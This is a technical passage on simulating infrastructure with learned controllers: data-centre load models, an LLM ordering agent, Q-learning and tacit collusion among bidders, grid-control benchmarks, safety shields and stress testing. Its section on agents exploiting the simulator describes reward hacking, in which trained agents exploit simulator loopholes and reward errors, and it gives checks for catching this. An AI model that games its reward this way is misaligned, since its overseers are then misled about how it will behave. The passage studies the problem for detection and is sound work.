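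*Modeling of Data Centers* (Mitra and Sundaresh, 2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, recommends existing phasor models for oscillations slower than about 10 hertz and for studies of load that disconnects and returns. It recommends EMT for faster interactions between controls. It also advises using PERC1, the newer load model described earlier, for both computers and cooling, although PERC1 cannot represent a ride-through curve with several steps. Its successor, PERC2, will add that.

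Talukdar, Marti and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Framework for Data Center*, start with a detailed model. PSCAD, a widely used EMT program, has no ready-made component for a UPS or for the software that coordinates a building's power supplies, so engineers have to build both. Their example is a 70 MW data centre with 22 computing blocks and 8 cooling blocks, each with its own devices, controls and measurements. Simulating all of it takes a lot of processor time and memory, so they suggest a hybrid that models the batteries, UPS units and critical transformers in full detail and the rows of similar computers as a single combined load. An engineer can also connect the real controller to a simulation that runs in real time. This removes doubts about whether a simulated controller matches the real one, but 1,000 three-minute runs would take 50 hours.

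Engineers can follow both sets of advice by using a detailed model to learn how a building reacts to a fault, then putting that reaction into a phasor model to see its effect on the grid. EPRI developed its phasor model this way, using a detailed simulation and laboratory tests.

Combining similar loads can give the wrong result if their dip counters have different settings. If four of ten 100 MW data centres disconnect after a third voltage dip, the simulation should lose 400 MW, but a single 1,000 MW load with one setting would lose either everything or nothing. The modeller should therefore group data centres by disconnection rule, as in the inventory.

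Published requirements are a poor substitute for measured behaviour. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) compared the rules of seven utilities and grid operators. Only ERCOT had a numerical target for how fast load must return after a disturbance, a proposed requirement that at least 90% return within a second of the voltage recovering. Dominion already required large loads to stay connected through several reclosing attempts, yet about 3,800 MW left its grid in July 2026. A simulation that assumed Dominion's customers complied would have shown almost none of that loss.

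NERC sent FERC a proposal for mandatory standards on computational loads in November 2026, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). The draft standards cover loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). The load points that dropped out in July 2024 averaged 25 MW, below that threshold, so planners may still have to estimate the behaviour of many sites of that size.

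### A battery trader, a pump scheduler and an ordering agent

A modeller might want to know whether the battery trading algorithm would leave any charge in the previous section's five batteries (50 MW and 100 MWh each) during an evening shortage. The trading company is unlikely to hand over its program, and its logs, even if the modeller could get them, would contain few shortages to fit a model to. An optimiser is therefore the best available form, provided it uses only information that the real program could have had.

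Each simulated hour, the optimiser receives the price forecast that existed at that hour, plans the rest of the day, and commits only the next hour. Using the forecast instead of the actual prices can change the study's result. Suppose the forecast puts the peak at six o'clock but the real shortage begins at eight. An optimiser given the actual prices waits until eight and delivers 250 MW, while one given the forecast sells from six and is empty by eight. The modeller should then compare the simulated output with the batteries' metered output on past days. If the real batteries usually keep some charge in reserve, the optimiser needs the same reserve. The inverters keep their own entry, with a supplier's model for any study of faults.

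The town's learned pump scheduler is an easier case, because the water company runs it and can supply the policy file. The study estimates how often homes lose water over a year. The scheduler decides once an hour, so 1,000 simulated years need 8.76 million decisions, which take about 15 minutes at a tenth of a millisecond each. An approximation would save at most those 15 minutes and would not reproduce the policy's behaviour in the rare conditions the study is about. So the modeller runs the frozen policy, together with the code that scales its inputs and any safety check around it.

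Most of the effort goes into the interface: how often the level meter reports, what the scheduler receives when the meter fails, how often a pump may start, and which version is in service. In a severe outage the frozen file will still return an action, but the company's staff or a fallback may overrule it, so the simulation needs to include these overrides too.

The ordering agent is a language model that reads stock levels, sales and suppliers' messages and places one order a day for each of 100 shops. Running it live throughout would cost the $73,000 worked out above. A cheaper plan is to query the real model in 5,000 sampled situations, ten times each, for $500. The ten answers show how much the agent varies when nothing else does. From them the modeller fits a rule, for example

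order = forecast sales + k × (target stock − actual stock) + random variation

where k is the share of the shortfall that the agent tries to make up in one day. The situations should include late deliveries and messages about shortages, since a sample of ordinary days would repeat the weakness of fitting to logs. The modeller should also record the exact model version and prompt, because a change to either one makes it a different agent.

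The modeller then uses the real model throughout five of the 200 runs, which costs about $1,800. If the shops run out of stock about as often in those runs as under the fitted rule, the modeller can use the rule for the other 195. If not, the modeller queries the model in the situations where the two disagreed and refits the rule. Some agents may never be matched by a fitted rule, most likely those that respond strongly to the wording of a message. For these, the modeller has to either pay for live calls or simulate fewer shops.

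## Letting agents learn inside the simulation

A modeller has to let agents update their policies during the run in two situations. In the first, the real controller keeps learning in service, as a trading program does when its owner retrains it on each week's results. In the second, the modeller wants to know how firms and software would adapt to something that does not exist yet, such as a new price cap, so logs and policy files cannot show their response. Otherwise, learning mostly adds computing time and randomness, and a frozen policy represents the controller better.

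### One learning step, with numbers

To set up learning, a modeller chooses the states, actions and rewards for the Q-learning formula given earlier, and decides when each run, called an episode, ends and starts over. For the valve in the invented town, the state is the tank level, rounded to the nearest 100 cubic metres, and whether the pumps have power. The agent can leave the factory's valve open or shut it. As before, the penalty is one point for each hour the factory is idle and twenty for each hour the homes have no water. Each episode is one day with an outage. With seven tank levels, two power conditions and two actions, the Q-learning table holds 28 scores.

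Suppose the pumps are out, the tank holds 200 cubic metres, and the scores are −10 for leaving the valve open and −11 for shutting it. The agent takes the action with the higher score and leaves the valve open. Nothing bad happens in the next hour, so the reward r is 0, but the tank falls to 100, where the better of the two scores is −30. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the Q-learning update gives

−10 + 0.1 × [0 + 0.9 × (−30) − (−10)] = −11.7

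Shutting the valve is now the higher-scoring action, so the agent will shut it the next time the tank is at 200 in an outage. The penalty for dry homes has moved back one hour in the table, and later episodes will move it back further.

An agent that always takes the best-scoring action learns nothing about the others, so during training it usually picks an action at random some of the time, say in one decision out of ten. If the modeller leaves this on after training, the simulated valve will randomly do the wrong thing about one hour in twenty.

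*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) distinguishes RL methods that learn scores, as Q-learning does, from those that adjust the policy directly. The most common direct method in grid research is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps.

### Why several learners unsettle each other

Q-learning relies on the average result of an action in a given state staying the same over time. Adding a second learner breaks this condition, because its changing behaviour is part of the first learner's environment.

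In a simple example, two batteries each have one hour's energy to sell at either six or seven in the evening. The price is $100 per MWh if only one battery sells in that hour and $40 if both do. Each battery's agent starts with a score of 70 for selling at six and 60 for selling at seven. The agents move a score halfway towards each new result (α = 0.5) and ignore future rewards (γ = 0).

| Evening | Both sell at | Price | New score for six | New score for seven |
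|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six | $40 | 55 | 60 |
| 2 | Seven | $40 | 55 | 50 |
| 3 | Six | $40 | 47.5 | 50 |
| 4 | Seven | $40 | 47.5 | 45 |

Each evening both agents leave the hour that paid badly and end up together in the other one. Suppose that on the fifth evening the first agent tries seven o'clock at random while the second sells at six. Both earn $100, each agent's score for its hour rises above 70, and neither has any reason to move again. If the second agent had made the random choice instead, their hours would have been swapped.

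Total sales are the same in both outcomes, but if the first battery is in a town at the end of a weak power line, the town has local supply at seven in only one of them. The modeller should therefore repeat the whole learning process with many random seeds and report how often each outcome occurs. Averaging the runs would show each battery selling half its energy in each hour, which doesn't happen in any run.

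*Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (Ding and Pournaras, 2026) describes a related difficulty, the credit assignment problem, at traffic lights that learn from their own queues. A long queue may come from a junction's own timing, from traffic released by a junction upstream, or from a blocked road downstream, and the reward is the same in all three cases. A junction that learns to clear its own queue quickly may only be moving the jam to the next junction.

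A central program that sees every junction during training can work out which agent caused which outcome. Ding and Pournaras argue in a position paper that infrastructure owners often cannot pool their data like this, and they favour agents that share what they have learned with their neighbours. The choice of training method also affects how realistic a simulation is. Controllers that belong to rival companies did not train together, so a modeller who trains them jointly will probably see more cooperation than the real ones would show.

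### The first learning agents

In the mid-1990s Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, built Aspen, a simulated economy of households, firms and government. Some of its agents learned by genetic algorithm (Basu, Pryor and colleagues, 1996, *Aspen*). The algorithm keeps a population of candidate rules, drops the ones that do badly and combines the ones that do well.

A second version added electricity, so that Sandia could study how power markets and power cuts affect the rest of the economy. *Aspen-EE* (Barton, Eidson and colleagues, 2000) explains how the model's shops, factories and fuel companies learn to set prices. Each day a firm checks whether its price, sales and profits have been rising or falling, and whether it charges more or less than the industry average. The four answers put it in one of 16 states. For each state, the firm stores the probabilities of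 lowering, raising and keeping its price. In the report's example, these start at 10%, 60% and 30%. After the firm raises its price and its profits drop, they become 15%, 50% and 35%. Unlike Q-learning, this method rewards a move only for its immediate result, not for the state it leads to.

The companies that generate electricity did not learn this way, although the study was mainly about them. They bid from tables that the user filled in and nudged their bids up or down according to recent sales. In the worked example, a company with costs of $32 per MWh and a target margin of 20% multiplies the margin by 1 when demand is normal and by 30 when demand is 30% above normal. Leaving out the small adjustment for recent sales, it bids

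32 × (1 + 1 × 0.2) = $38.40 on a normal day, and 32 × (1 + 30 × 0.2) = $224 on the peak day

A price spike in a model like this comes from the table, not from anything an agent has discovered.

Barton and colleagues simulated two electricity markets side by side. Without price caps, the second market was consistently more expensive. With the same cap on both, prices in the first mostly rose by 12 to 15% and prices in the second fell by 10 to 30%, making the first more expensive. The generating company with lower costs settled on selling as much as it could in the first market, while its higher-cost rival kept shifting between the two. Barton and colleagues call these results consistent with expected economic behaviour. However, they plot only one price path for each market and scenario, so readers cannot tell how much prices vary with the random seed.

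Other simulators followed the same approach. *SEPIA. A simulator for electric power industry agents* (Harp, Brignone and colleagues, 2000) describes one built on adaptive agents and meant to be usable by non-experts. *Simulating Economic Effects of Disruptions in the Telecommunications Infrastructure* (Barton, Eidson and colleagues, 2004) describes CommAspen, Sandia's successor simulator, which added telecommunications and banking.

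### What learning changed in an electricity auction

*Market Power and Efficiency in a Computational Electricity Market* (Nicolaisen, Petrov and Tesfatsion, 2001) describes a careful early experiment in which every buyer and seller in an auction learned what price to offer. In each round the auction paired the highest bidder with the cheapest seller, at a price midway between their offers, then moved on to the next pair.

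The traders learned by a version of the Roth–Erev method, which two economists had designed to match how people behave in laboratory games. Each trader keeps a strength for every possible price and picks a price with probability proportional to its strength. Earning a profit at a price raises that price's strength, and old strengths fade. The experiments covered nine markets, with different numbers and sizes of traders, and three settings of the learning method, with 100 random seeds for each combination.

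In almost every case the traders captured at least 90% of the available profit. Learning hardly changed how it was divided, because both sides learned to bargain and their efforts largely cancelled out. In one market, some buyers could pay up to $37 per MWh, the cheapest seller had costs of $11, and the price under perfect competition would have been $14. If they had offered their true values and costs, the midpoint rule, which sets the price halfway between bid and ask, would have given $24, so the seller had an advantage before any learning. After learning, those buyers bid about $24 on average and the seller asked about $15. The midpoint of those averages is $19.50, still well above $14.

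The learning method mattered more for efficiency. In an earlier study by the same authors, traders learned by genetic algorithm, copying the offers of successful traders, and far more of the profit was lost. A trader who copies someone with different costs often makes an offer that nobody can match.

Nicolaisen and colleagues also report a mistake. Early drafts said that the traders used the original Roth–Erev method, but the team later found that their code contained a small change. In the original method, a round without profit reduces the strength of every price by the same fraction, so the trader's probabilities of choosing each price stay the same. In the changed version, the failed price loses strength faster than the others. With three prices of equal strength and the paper's "best-fit" settings, one round without profit cuts the chance of repeating the failed price from 33% to 31%.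 The change made the market work better, but a researcher who had followed the published description would have got different results. Modellers should therefore archive the code that produced their results, since the name of an algorithm is not enough to reproduce them.

### Learned bidding and tacit collusion

Tacit collusion occurs when competitors keep prices high without agreeing to or communicating with each other. Whether a simulation can show it depends on two easily overlooked settings: the discount factor γ and the contents of the state.

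Suppose two power stations can each produce 100 MW at a cost of $30 per MWh, and demand is 100 MW. Each can bid $50 or $60, and they share the demand if their bids are equal. At $60 each earns 50 × 30 = $1,500 an hour. If one drops to $50, it takes the whole market and earns 100 × 20 = $2,000, and the other earns nothing. If both bid $50, each earns $1,000. An agent with γ = 0 learns to bid $50 because that earns more whatever the rival bids.

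Now suppose each agent observes the rival's last bid and gives weight to future rewards. Each bids $60 until the other undercuts it, then bids $50 from then on. Staying at $60 is worth 1,500 ÷ (1 − γ), while undercutting is worth 2,000 + 1,000γ ÷ (1 − γ), so staying is worth more when γ is above 0.5. Two learners may not learn this pair of policies, and they cannot if γ is zero or the state omits the rival's bids.

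The Roth–Erev traders of 2001 fall into that category. They react to their last profit and do not look ahead, so that auction's high efficiency is weak evidence about software that looks ahead. The pricing rule also matters. Nicolaisen and colleagues note that implicit collusion is easier when every seller receives the same price, and *Learning agents in an artificial power exchange* (Guerci and Ivaldi, 2008) compares learning bidders under that rule and under one that prices each trade separately.

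High prices in a simulation do not prove collusion, because agents that have not finished learning can also bid too high. To distinguish the two, the modeller can force one agent to undercut its rival for a single round. If the rival cuts its price in response and both prices later climb back, the agents have learned to punish undercutting. If the rival does nothing, the high price probably results from poor learning. When the discount factor γ and inputs of the real trading software are unknown, the study should include runs with and without foresight.

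### Learning to run a power grid

Most recent work on learning agents in infrastructure concerns the control of transmission grids. RTE, the French grid operator, publishes an open-source simulator called Grid2Op. In 2019 it began a series of competitions that use the simulator, called Learning to Run a Power Network. Later editions, up to 2023, addressed themes such as trust and carbon neutrality, according to van der Sar and colleagues.

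An agent in Grid2Op can change the output of generators, which costs money, or reroute power by switching, which costs almost nothing. Each substation has two busbars, which are conductors that lines, generators and loads connect to. Moving some of these connections from one busbar to the other splits the substation in two and changes the flow on the surrounding lines. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 2⁶ − 2³ − 1 = 55 possible rearrangements, and some substations in the larger test grids have more than 65,000. Searching this many options is difficult with conventional optimisation, which is why there is interest in RL.

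*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turned the simulator into a standard test with 39 tasks on grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations. The state includes generation, demand and the loading of every line. Each episode covers a month in five-minute steps, during which maintenance and, in some tasks, random failures take lines out of service. The reward combines survival, spare capacity on the lines and the cost of changing generation. An agent's score is the average share of the month it keeps the grid running before a collapse.

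Other researchers train agents to act during a cascade. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (Meng, Xu and Zhu, 2025), up to three shocks hit a simulated grid in succession, and the agent sets the output of every generator after each one. Zhou, He and colleagues trained a PPO agent in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025). Their agent may disconnect one line, or do nothing, between successive waves of failures, which in historical cascades are typically 10 to 20 minutes apart. They found that deliberate disconnections reduced the risk on grids of 14 and 118 nodes, and that a small set of lines accounted for most of the useful disconnections.

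*Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (Liu and Tian, 2026) trains a neural network to predict what follows each action, rather than using RL. Liu and Tian generated the training data by restarting Grid2Op from 2,860 stressed states and trying several actions from each, for 22,880 simulated branches in all. Their controller predicts five steps ahead for every permitted action, takes the safest one, and then predicts again.

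| Study and measure | Test grid | Learned controller | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues, share of month survived | 14 substations | 0.99 (PPO with a written idle rule) | 0.74 (PPO alone) |
| The same | 36 substations | 0.29 (PPO with a written recovery rule) | 0.06 (PPO alone) |
| The same | 118 substations, with random failures | 0.28 (PPO with a written recovery rule) | 0.04 (PPO alone) |
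| Meng and colleagues, episodes won | 14 nodes | 95.5% | 93.3% (all generators at full output) |
| The same | 118 nodes | 97.8% | 97.0% (all generators at half output) |
| Liu and Tian, episodes ending in grid failure | Grid2Op | 12.2% | 53.3% (do nothing); 11.1% (simulator tries each action) |

Under the idle rule, the agent does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. The recovery rule also returns the grid to its original layout in quiet periods. On the small grid, the idle rule alone lets PPO last almost a full month, up from 0.74 of a month. On the larger grids, even the best agent lasts about nine days on average, though each agent had at most 48 hours of training. The written rules around a deployed grid agent may therefore determine much of its behaviour.

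Results from Meng and colleagues show how a weak comparison can make an agent look better than it is. On the 118-node grid, the trained agent succeeded in 97.8% of episodes, against 51.7% for random settings. But it beat a fixed setting of half output by only eight episodes in a thousand, which is within chance. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their agent mostly chose similar actions.

Liu and Tian compare their network with a more demanding baseline, a controller that runs the simulator itself on each candidate action. The network performs nearly as well. All their failure rates are multiples of 1/90, so the difference between 12.2% and 11.1% may be a single episode.

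Few learning environments cover more than one infrastructure. Sahu, Venkatraman and Macwan (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Environment for Cyber-Resilient Power Distribution System*, joined a local electricity network to the data network that monitors it. One agent reroutes data around routers that an attacker has flooded, and its reward is the number of packets that reach the grid operator. A second agent opens and closes switches to restore power after a line fault. It receives 20 points when every critical customer has power, and until then it loses one point per step for each critical customer without power. The two problems belong together because switching alone may not restore power if the connection to the equipment is lost during an attack.

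### A good controller and a faithful one

All these scores measure how well a trained agent performs. Someone simulating existing infrastructure usually needs to know what the installed controller will do, including its mistakes, so an agent that performs better than that controller can make the simulation less accurate.

The town's valve shows how large the difference can be. In an earlier section, an RL policy trained on outages of one to four hours learned to leave the factory's valve open. If it does the same in an outage from noon until ten at night, the tank is empty at six and the homes have no water for four hours. If the modeller instead leaves learning switched on and simulates the ten-hour outage thousands of times, the agent learns to shut the factory's valve at noon. The homes alone use 60 cubic metres an hour, so a full tank then lasts them exactly ten hours. The agent loses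 10 points for the idle factory, compared with 84 for leaving the valve open. In the simulation, nobody runs out of water, because the simulated agent has trained on a ten-hour outage and the real one has not.

The modeller should restore the controller's policy to its starting version before each run. During a run, the controller should learn no faster than it would in service. If the owner retrains the controller once a week, the simulated controller should update once per simulated week, using only the data the owner would have had.

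When the real policy is unavailable and the modeller has to train a stand-in, the stand-in should copy the real agent's reward, inputs, written rules and amount of training. Improving any of these makes the stand-in a worse predictor of the real agent. If a utility runs PPO without an idle rule, a stand-in that has one will keep the simulated grid running through months in which the real grid would have failed. The modeller should also train the stand-in several times with different seeds, because the same training could have produced a different policy from the one deployed.

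Findings can also depend on how the learning settings are tuned. Nicolaisen and colleagues first adjusted their settings until each trader settled on a clear favourite price. This put the setting that controls how much a trader experiments at 0.97, while the values that fit human players lie between 0.02 and 0.30. When they repeated the experiment with the human values, the main findings held, so they do not depend on settings chosen for convenience.

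Controllers that nobody has built yet have no behaviour to copy, so the best available method is to train agents with several plausible rewards and report the range of results as scenarios.

### When agents exploit the simulator

Training rewards any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that exploits errors in the simulator. If the simulator does not track a battery's charge, a trading agent will learn to sell in every expensive hour, even when the battery is empty. If the agent is being trained for installation, the result is a controller that fails once installed. If it represents a real controller, the simulation shows behaviour that the real controller could never produce.

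Power-grid simulators have several loopholes that an agent could exploit. In Marchesini and colleagues' configuration of Grid2Op, a line that stays overloaded for more than two steps is disconnected. If the count restarts once the flow drops, an agent could overload a line for ten minutes, relieve it for five and repeat this all month. The reward penalizes overloads, which discourages this but does not forbid it. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, and that they cannot connect every element to every busbar, whereas the simulated agent can.

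The reward can contain errors too. Zhou and colleagues subtract 100 × (1 − e^(−0.01N)) points for N lines lost in a wave, plus the fraction of demand that the wave cuts off. Losing one line therefore subtracts 0.995 points, and cutting off half the demand subtracts 0.5. They wanted the two terms to carry similar weight, but an agent that follows this reward closely would give up half the demand to save a line. They also subtract 100 points when the power-flow calculation finds no solution, and Meng and colleagues add a bonus when it finds one for at least half of the separate parts of the grid. Such terms teach an agent to avoid states that the solver cannot handle, even though a real grid could survive some of them.

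Accounting checks expose many of these faults. Over any run, a battery cannot deliver more energy than it stored, and a tank cannot supply more water than it received plus what it held at the start. Nicolaisen and colleagues' auction allowed a similar check, because the traders' total profit could not exceed what they would earn under perfect competition. A run that scored above 100% of that amount would have revealed a programming error.

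Commands that stay at a limit for hours, or flip at every time step, are also often a sign that the agent is exploiting a flaw in the simulator. A modeller can then freeze the policy and run it again in a different simulator, or in the same one with shorter time steps, a delayed meter reading and a little noise on the inputs. A sound policy should lose some of its score, while one that depends on a flaw is likely to lose most of it. The test takes little computation because it needs no further training.

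## Specifying what a learned controller does outside its training conditions

A learned controller that exploits no flaw in the simulator can still become unpredictable in a disaster. Planners simulate hurricanes, week-long outages and simultaneous failures because these events do the most damage, but real systems have the fewest records of them. The modeller therefore most needs to know how the controller behaves in conditions where nobody has data on it. Engineers call these conditions off-distribution, meaning unlike the controller's training conditions. Longer logs rarely help, because another ten years of ordinary days add no information about a week without power.

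### A precise answer with nothing behind it

Take a town ten times the size of the earlier one, with a tank of 6,000 cubic metres and pumps that deliver up to 900 cubic metres an hour. A learned controller sets the pumping rate from the demand it measures. In training, demand always lay between 500 and 900 cubic metres an hour, and the controller learned to pump exactly as much as the town used. At least two formulas do this:

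A: pumping = demand

B: pumping = demand − 3 × max(0, demand − 900)

Formula B is a tiny neural network. Its last term stays at zero until demand passes 900 and then grows, which is how the most common type of artificial neuron works. The two formulas agree at every demand up to 900, so training data from that range cannot distinguish them. If a heat wave and a large fire push demand to 1,000, formula A gives 1,000, which the pumps cut to 900, and formula B gives 700. Neither formula produces an error message. Real networks contain thousands of such terms, and the random numbers at the start of training partly determine which way each one bends outside the data.

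If the modeller has the real policy file and it contains formula B, the simulation will correctly show the network outputting 700. If the modeller has only an approximation or a stand-in, the 700 is a guess. Whether the pumps will follow that output depends on the interface, later updates by the supplier and whether the output reaches them. Retraining on the same data could turn B into A without changing any decision on an ordinary day.

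### What reaches the equipment

Operators surround learned controllers with safety checks and fallbacks that seldom activate in normal operation, so in an emergency the controller's output often does not reach the equipment.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a safety check on a learned grid controller. Malik trained a PPO agent on a 14-substation test grid in Grid2Op, the simulator described in the previous section. Under normal conditions, the agent kept the grid running for an average of 164 out of 200 steps. When Malik forced a line out of service, the grid lasted only 50 steps. A second version of the controller had a safety check that simulated each proposed action one step ahead. If the action would load any line above 98% of its capacity, the check blocked it and the controller did nothing for that step.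 With the check, the grid lasted 158 steps after an outage, and the check blocked 23.6 actions per episode, about one in seven.

A simulation that ran only the network would therefore have shown the grid collapsing in about a third of the time. If the check had been badly designed, the same simulation would have shown the grid collapsing too late. Even with the check, the most heavily loaded line reached 114% of its capacity on average, probably because doing nothing is not always safe once a line is out. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because Malik ran only 30 episodes under normal conditions and 20 with a forced outage, the manuscript still contains placeholder figures, and the agent completed all 200 steps without a check on a larger grid.

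The modeller should find out what triggers each of the controller's fallbacks as well as what each one does. Few controllers check whether they are outside their training range. A fallback more often starts because a sensor has failed or a limit has been crossed, so a controller can be far outside its training range and still be following its learned policy.

### Detecting that the simulation has left the training range

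The modeller first records the lowest and highest value of every input during training, and the range of training conditions that the policy does not observe, such as outage length. If the supplier will not release the training data, the modeller can use the logs instead, although a controller trained in simulation may have been trained on conditions that the logs do not contain.

Checking each input separately is easy but misses unusual combinations. Suppose that in training the tank was always nearly full when demand was high, because operators filled it before hot days, and that it fell to 1,000 cubic metres only on winter nights with demand at 500. A demand of 900 and a level of 1,000 then each lie within the recorded range, but the policy never met them together. A second check catches this by measuring the distance to the closest training state:

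distance = smallest value of √[(demand difference ÷ 400)² + (level difference ÷ 5,000)²]

Dividing by the widths of the two ranges keeps the large number of cubic metres in the tank from outweighing the demand. If the nearest training states are a demand of 900 with a tank level of 5,500 and a demand of 500 with a level of 1,000, their distances are 0.9 and 1.0. The result is the smaller distance, 0.9, whereas an ordinary state might have a neighbour within 0.02.

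To set the alarm level, the modeller holds back some of the training states, measures their distances and takes the value that 99% of them stay below. At that setting, about 88 hours of an ordinary simulated year will trigger false alarms. False alarms use extra computing time, but a missed alarm can hide the failure that the study is meant to find, so it is better to set the level too low than too high.

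### Branching into specified behaviours

When the simulated state leaves the training range, the simulation saves its complete state and continues from that point several times, each with a different controller behaviour. Every branch should receive the same later weather, demand and equipment failures, so that any difference in outcome comes from the controller. If the state returns to the training range, the learned policy takes over again, except in branches where the real equipment would need a manual reset first.

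In the town with the 6,000 cubic metre tank, suppose that demand is 800 and the controller is pumping 800 when the fire starts. Demand jumps to 1,000, and the tank is full. The time until it runs dry is

hours = 6,000 ÷ (1,000 − pumping)

| Behaviour in the branch | When the real controller might do this | Pumping (m³/h) | Tank lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own output (formula B) | No check notices the unusual demand | 700 | 20 hours |
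| Last action held | The demand meter stops reporting | 800 | 30 hours |
| Simple level rule | A written fallback pumps at its cap of 900 until the tank is full | 900 | 60 hours |
| Disconnection | A safety check stops the pumps until someone resets them | 0 | 6 hours |
| Worst permitted action | An unknown fault, or an attacker in control | 0 | 6 hours |

In this case the worst permitted action is the same as disconnection, but the two often differ. A battery that disconnects during a shortage stops supplying power, while one that charges at full power makes the shortage worse. The modeller also has to define "worst" in terms of a particular outcome, and may have to search for the worst sequence of actions, since it can begin with a harmless step such as selling the battery's charge early.

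The study should report the whole range, from 6 to 60 hours. In two of the four branches, the town is already dry when a mobile pump arrives after 24 hours, but the average of the first four rows, 29 hours, would suggest that the pump comes in time.

Some decisions are sound even when the range of outcomes is wide. Suppose the water company can send a crew that reaches the pumps in three hours and runs them by hand at 900 cubic metres an hour. Even if the pumps are off until then, the tank still holds 3,000 cubic metres when the crew arrives. At a net loss of 100 an hour, that lasts another 30 hours, which is long enough for the mobile pump to arrive. Sending the crew and ordering the mobile pump therefore works in every branch. Ordering the mobile pump without sending the crew does not, and waiting two days for demand to fall works only under the level rule.

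The table also shows which missing fact is worth finding out. If the nearest crew were ten hours away, the plan would fail only in the branches where the pumps stop. The company would then need to know whether any safety check can stop the pumps, and the supplier might be able to answer that.

*CityLearn v3* (2026), a simulator for groups of buildings that share solar panels and batteries, can already introduce failures in the measurements and forecasts a controller receives, the commands it sends, and the equipment itself. Each failure is a short record with a start, an end and a type, so the modeller does not have to change the controller's code. For example, a battery can stay in the scenario but not respond to commands for three hours.

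The number of branches grows quickly when several controllers leave their ranges at once. With five possible behaviours per controller, three controllers have 125 combinations and ten have almost 10 million. Controllers from one supplier probably share a fallback, so the modeller can assign them the same branch. For the rest, the modeller can change one controller at a time, which takes 41 runs for ten controllers. This misses failures that occur only when two controllers go wrong together, as can happen with two pumping stations that can each cover for the other.

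### Searching for likely failures

The modeller can narrow the range by finding out which failures are likely enough to matter. Adaptive stress testing does this by turning the search into an RL problem. An adversary chooses the disturbances, such as equipment faults or sudden demand, and tries to make the system fail in the most probable way. Its reward has three parts:

- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.
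- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses points according to how far the system was from failing. For a tank this could be the lowest level reached.

The first part adds up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, because logarithms add where probabilities multiply. Suppose a pump trip, a large fire and a stuck level meter occur independently, with probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 50 and 1 in 20. A trip and a fire together have a probability of 1 in 5,000, which has a natural logarithm of −8.5. A trip and a stuck meter have a probability of 1 in 2,000, with a logarithm of −7.6. If both pairs empty the tank, the adversary will choose the trip and stuck meter because that pair is more likely.

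The method needs a simulator that can run the controller, but not access to the controller's code. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US aviation regulator supplied the prototype as a compiled program that hid its internal state. Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a model built on radar records, favouring those likely to lead to a close encounter. From each, the adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow, and searched for a path that brought the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It found such a path in 18 of the 100 encounters.

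That 18% is not a failure rate. In a separate evaluation of a later version, the failure rate was 1.7 in 10,000 over about 6 million simulated encounters, so 100 random encounters would most likely have included no failures. The search was useful for showing how failures happen. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to react to the first instruction, so the one that then began to climb was below the other.

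The search's results depend on the probabilities the modeller supplies. Lee and colleagues point out that their simulator left out the early traffic alerts pilots receive, so some of the sudden manoeuvres it found are even rarer in reality than in the model. This is a serious limit for infrastructure, since nobody has good figures for how often a heat wave, a fire and a stuck meter coincide. The search found no collision in the other 82 encounters, but that proves little because it may have missed one.

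Lee and colleagues also describe a version of adaptive stress testing that looks for cases where one system fails and another does not. A water company could use it to compare a retrained controller with the one it replaces. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to ship systems assembled from linked black-box simulators. Many infrastructure studies use a similar arrangement.

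### Bounding what a network can output

A search finds examples of failure, while a formal bound proves that a network's output cannot go beyond a certain value for any input in a stated range. The proof works by calculating how each operation in the network changes that range.

For formula B, let the measured demand be anything from 500 to 1,000. The term max(0, demand − 900) then lies between 0 and 100. Taking the extremes of each term separately gives a lowest output of 500 − 300 = 200 and a highest of 1,000 − 0 = 1,000. This bound is correct but loose, because demand cannot be 500 and 1,000 at the same time. Splitting the range at 900 tightens it. Below 900, the output equals demand, so it lies between 500 and 900. Above 900, the formula simplifies to 2,700 − 2 × demand, which lies between 700 and 900. The network's output is therefore never below 500 for demand in this range.

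This result means that, in the worked example, the network by itself cannot empty the tank in less than 6,000 ÷ (1,000 − 500) = 12 hours, even if the demand meter gives a false reading anywhere between 500 and 1,000. Only a safety check, a fault or an attacker could still cause the six-hour branch.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, computed such bounds for neural networks that replace grid operators' slow search for the cheapest generator settings that respect every limit. They trained each network on 40,000 patterns of demand, with every load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, and tested it on 5,000 others. On a grid with 57 nodes and a total load of 1,250 MW, one network never broke the generators' power limits in the test, but the proven bound on its violations was 2.37 units, or 237 MW on the customary base of 100 MW. The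 true worst case lies somewhere between zero and that bound. When they added the bound to the training objective, it fell to 1.31 units.

A bound can also be too loose to use. On a 793-node grid, a network that predicted voltages had a certified worst case of 3,820 units, almost 30 times the grid's entire load. Training with the bound reduced this to 4.66 units, but such training took up to 42% longer. Giraud and colleagues attribute the large figures partly to time limits on the proof.

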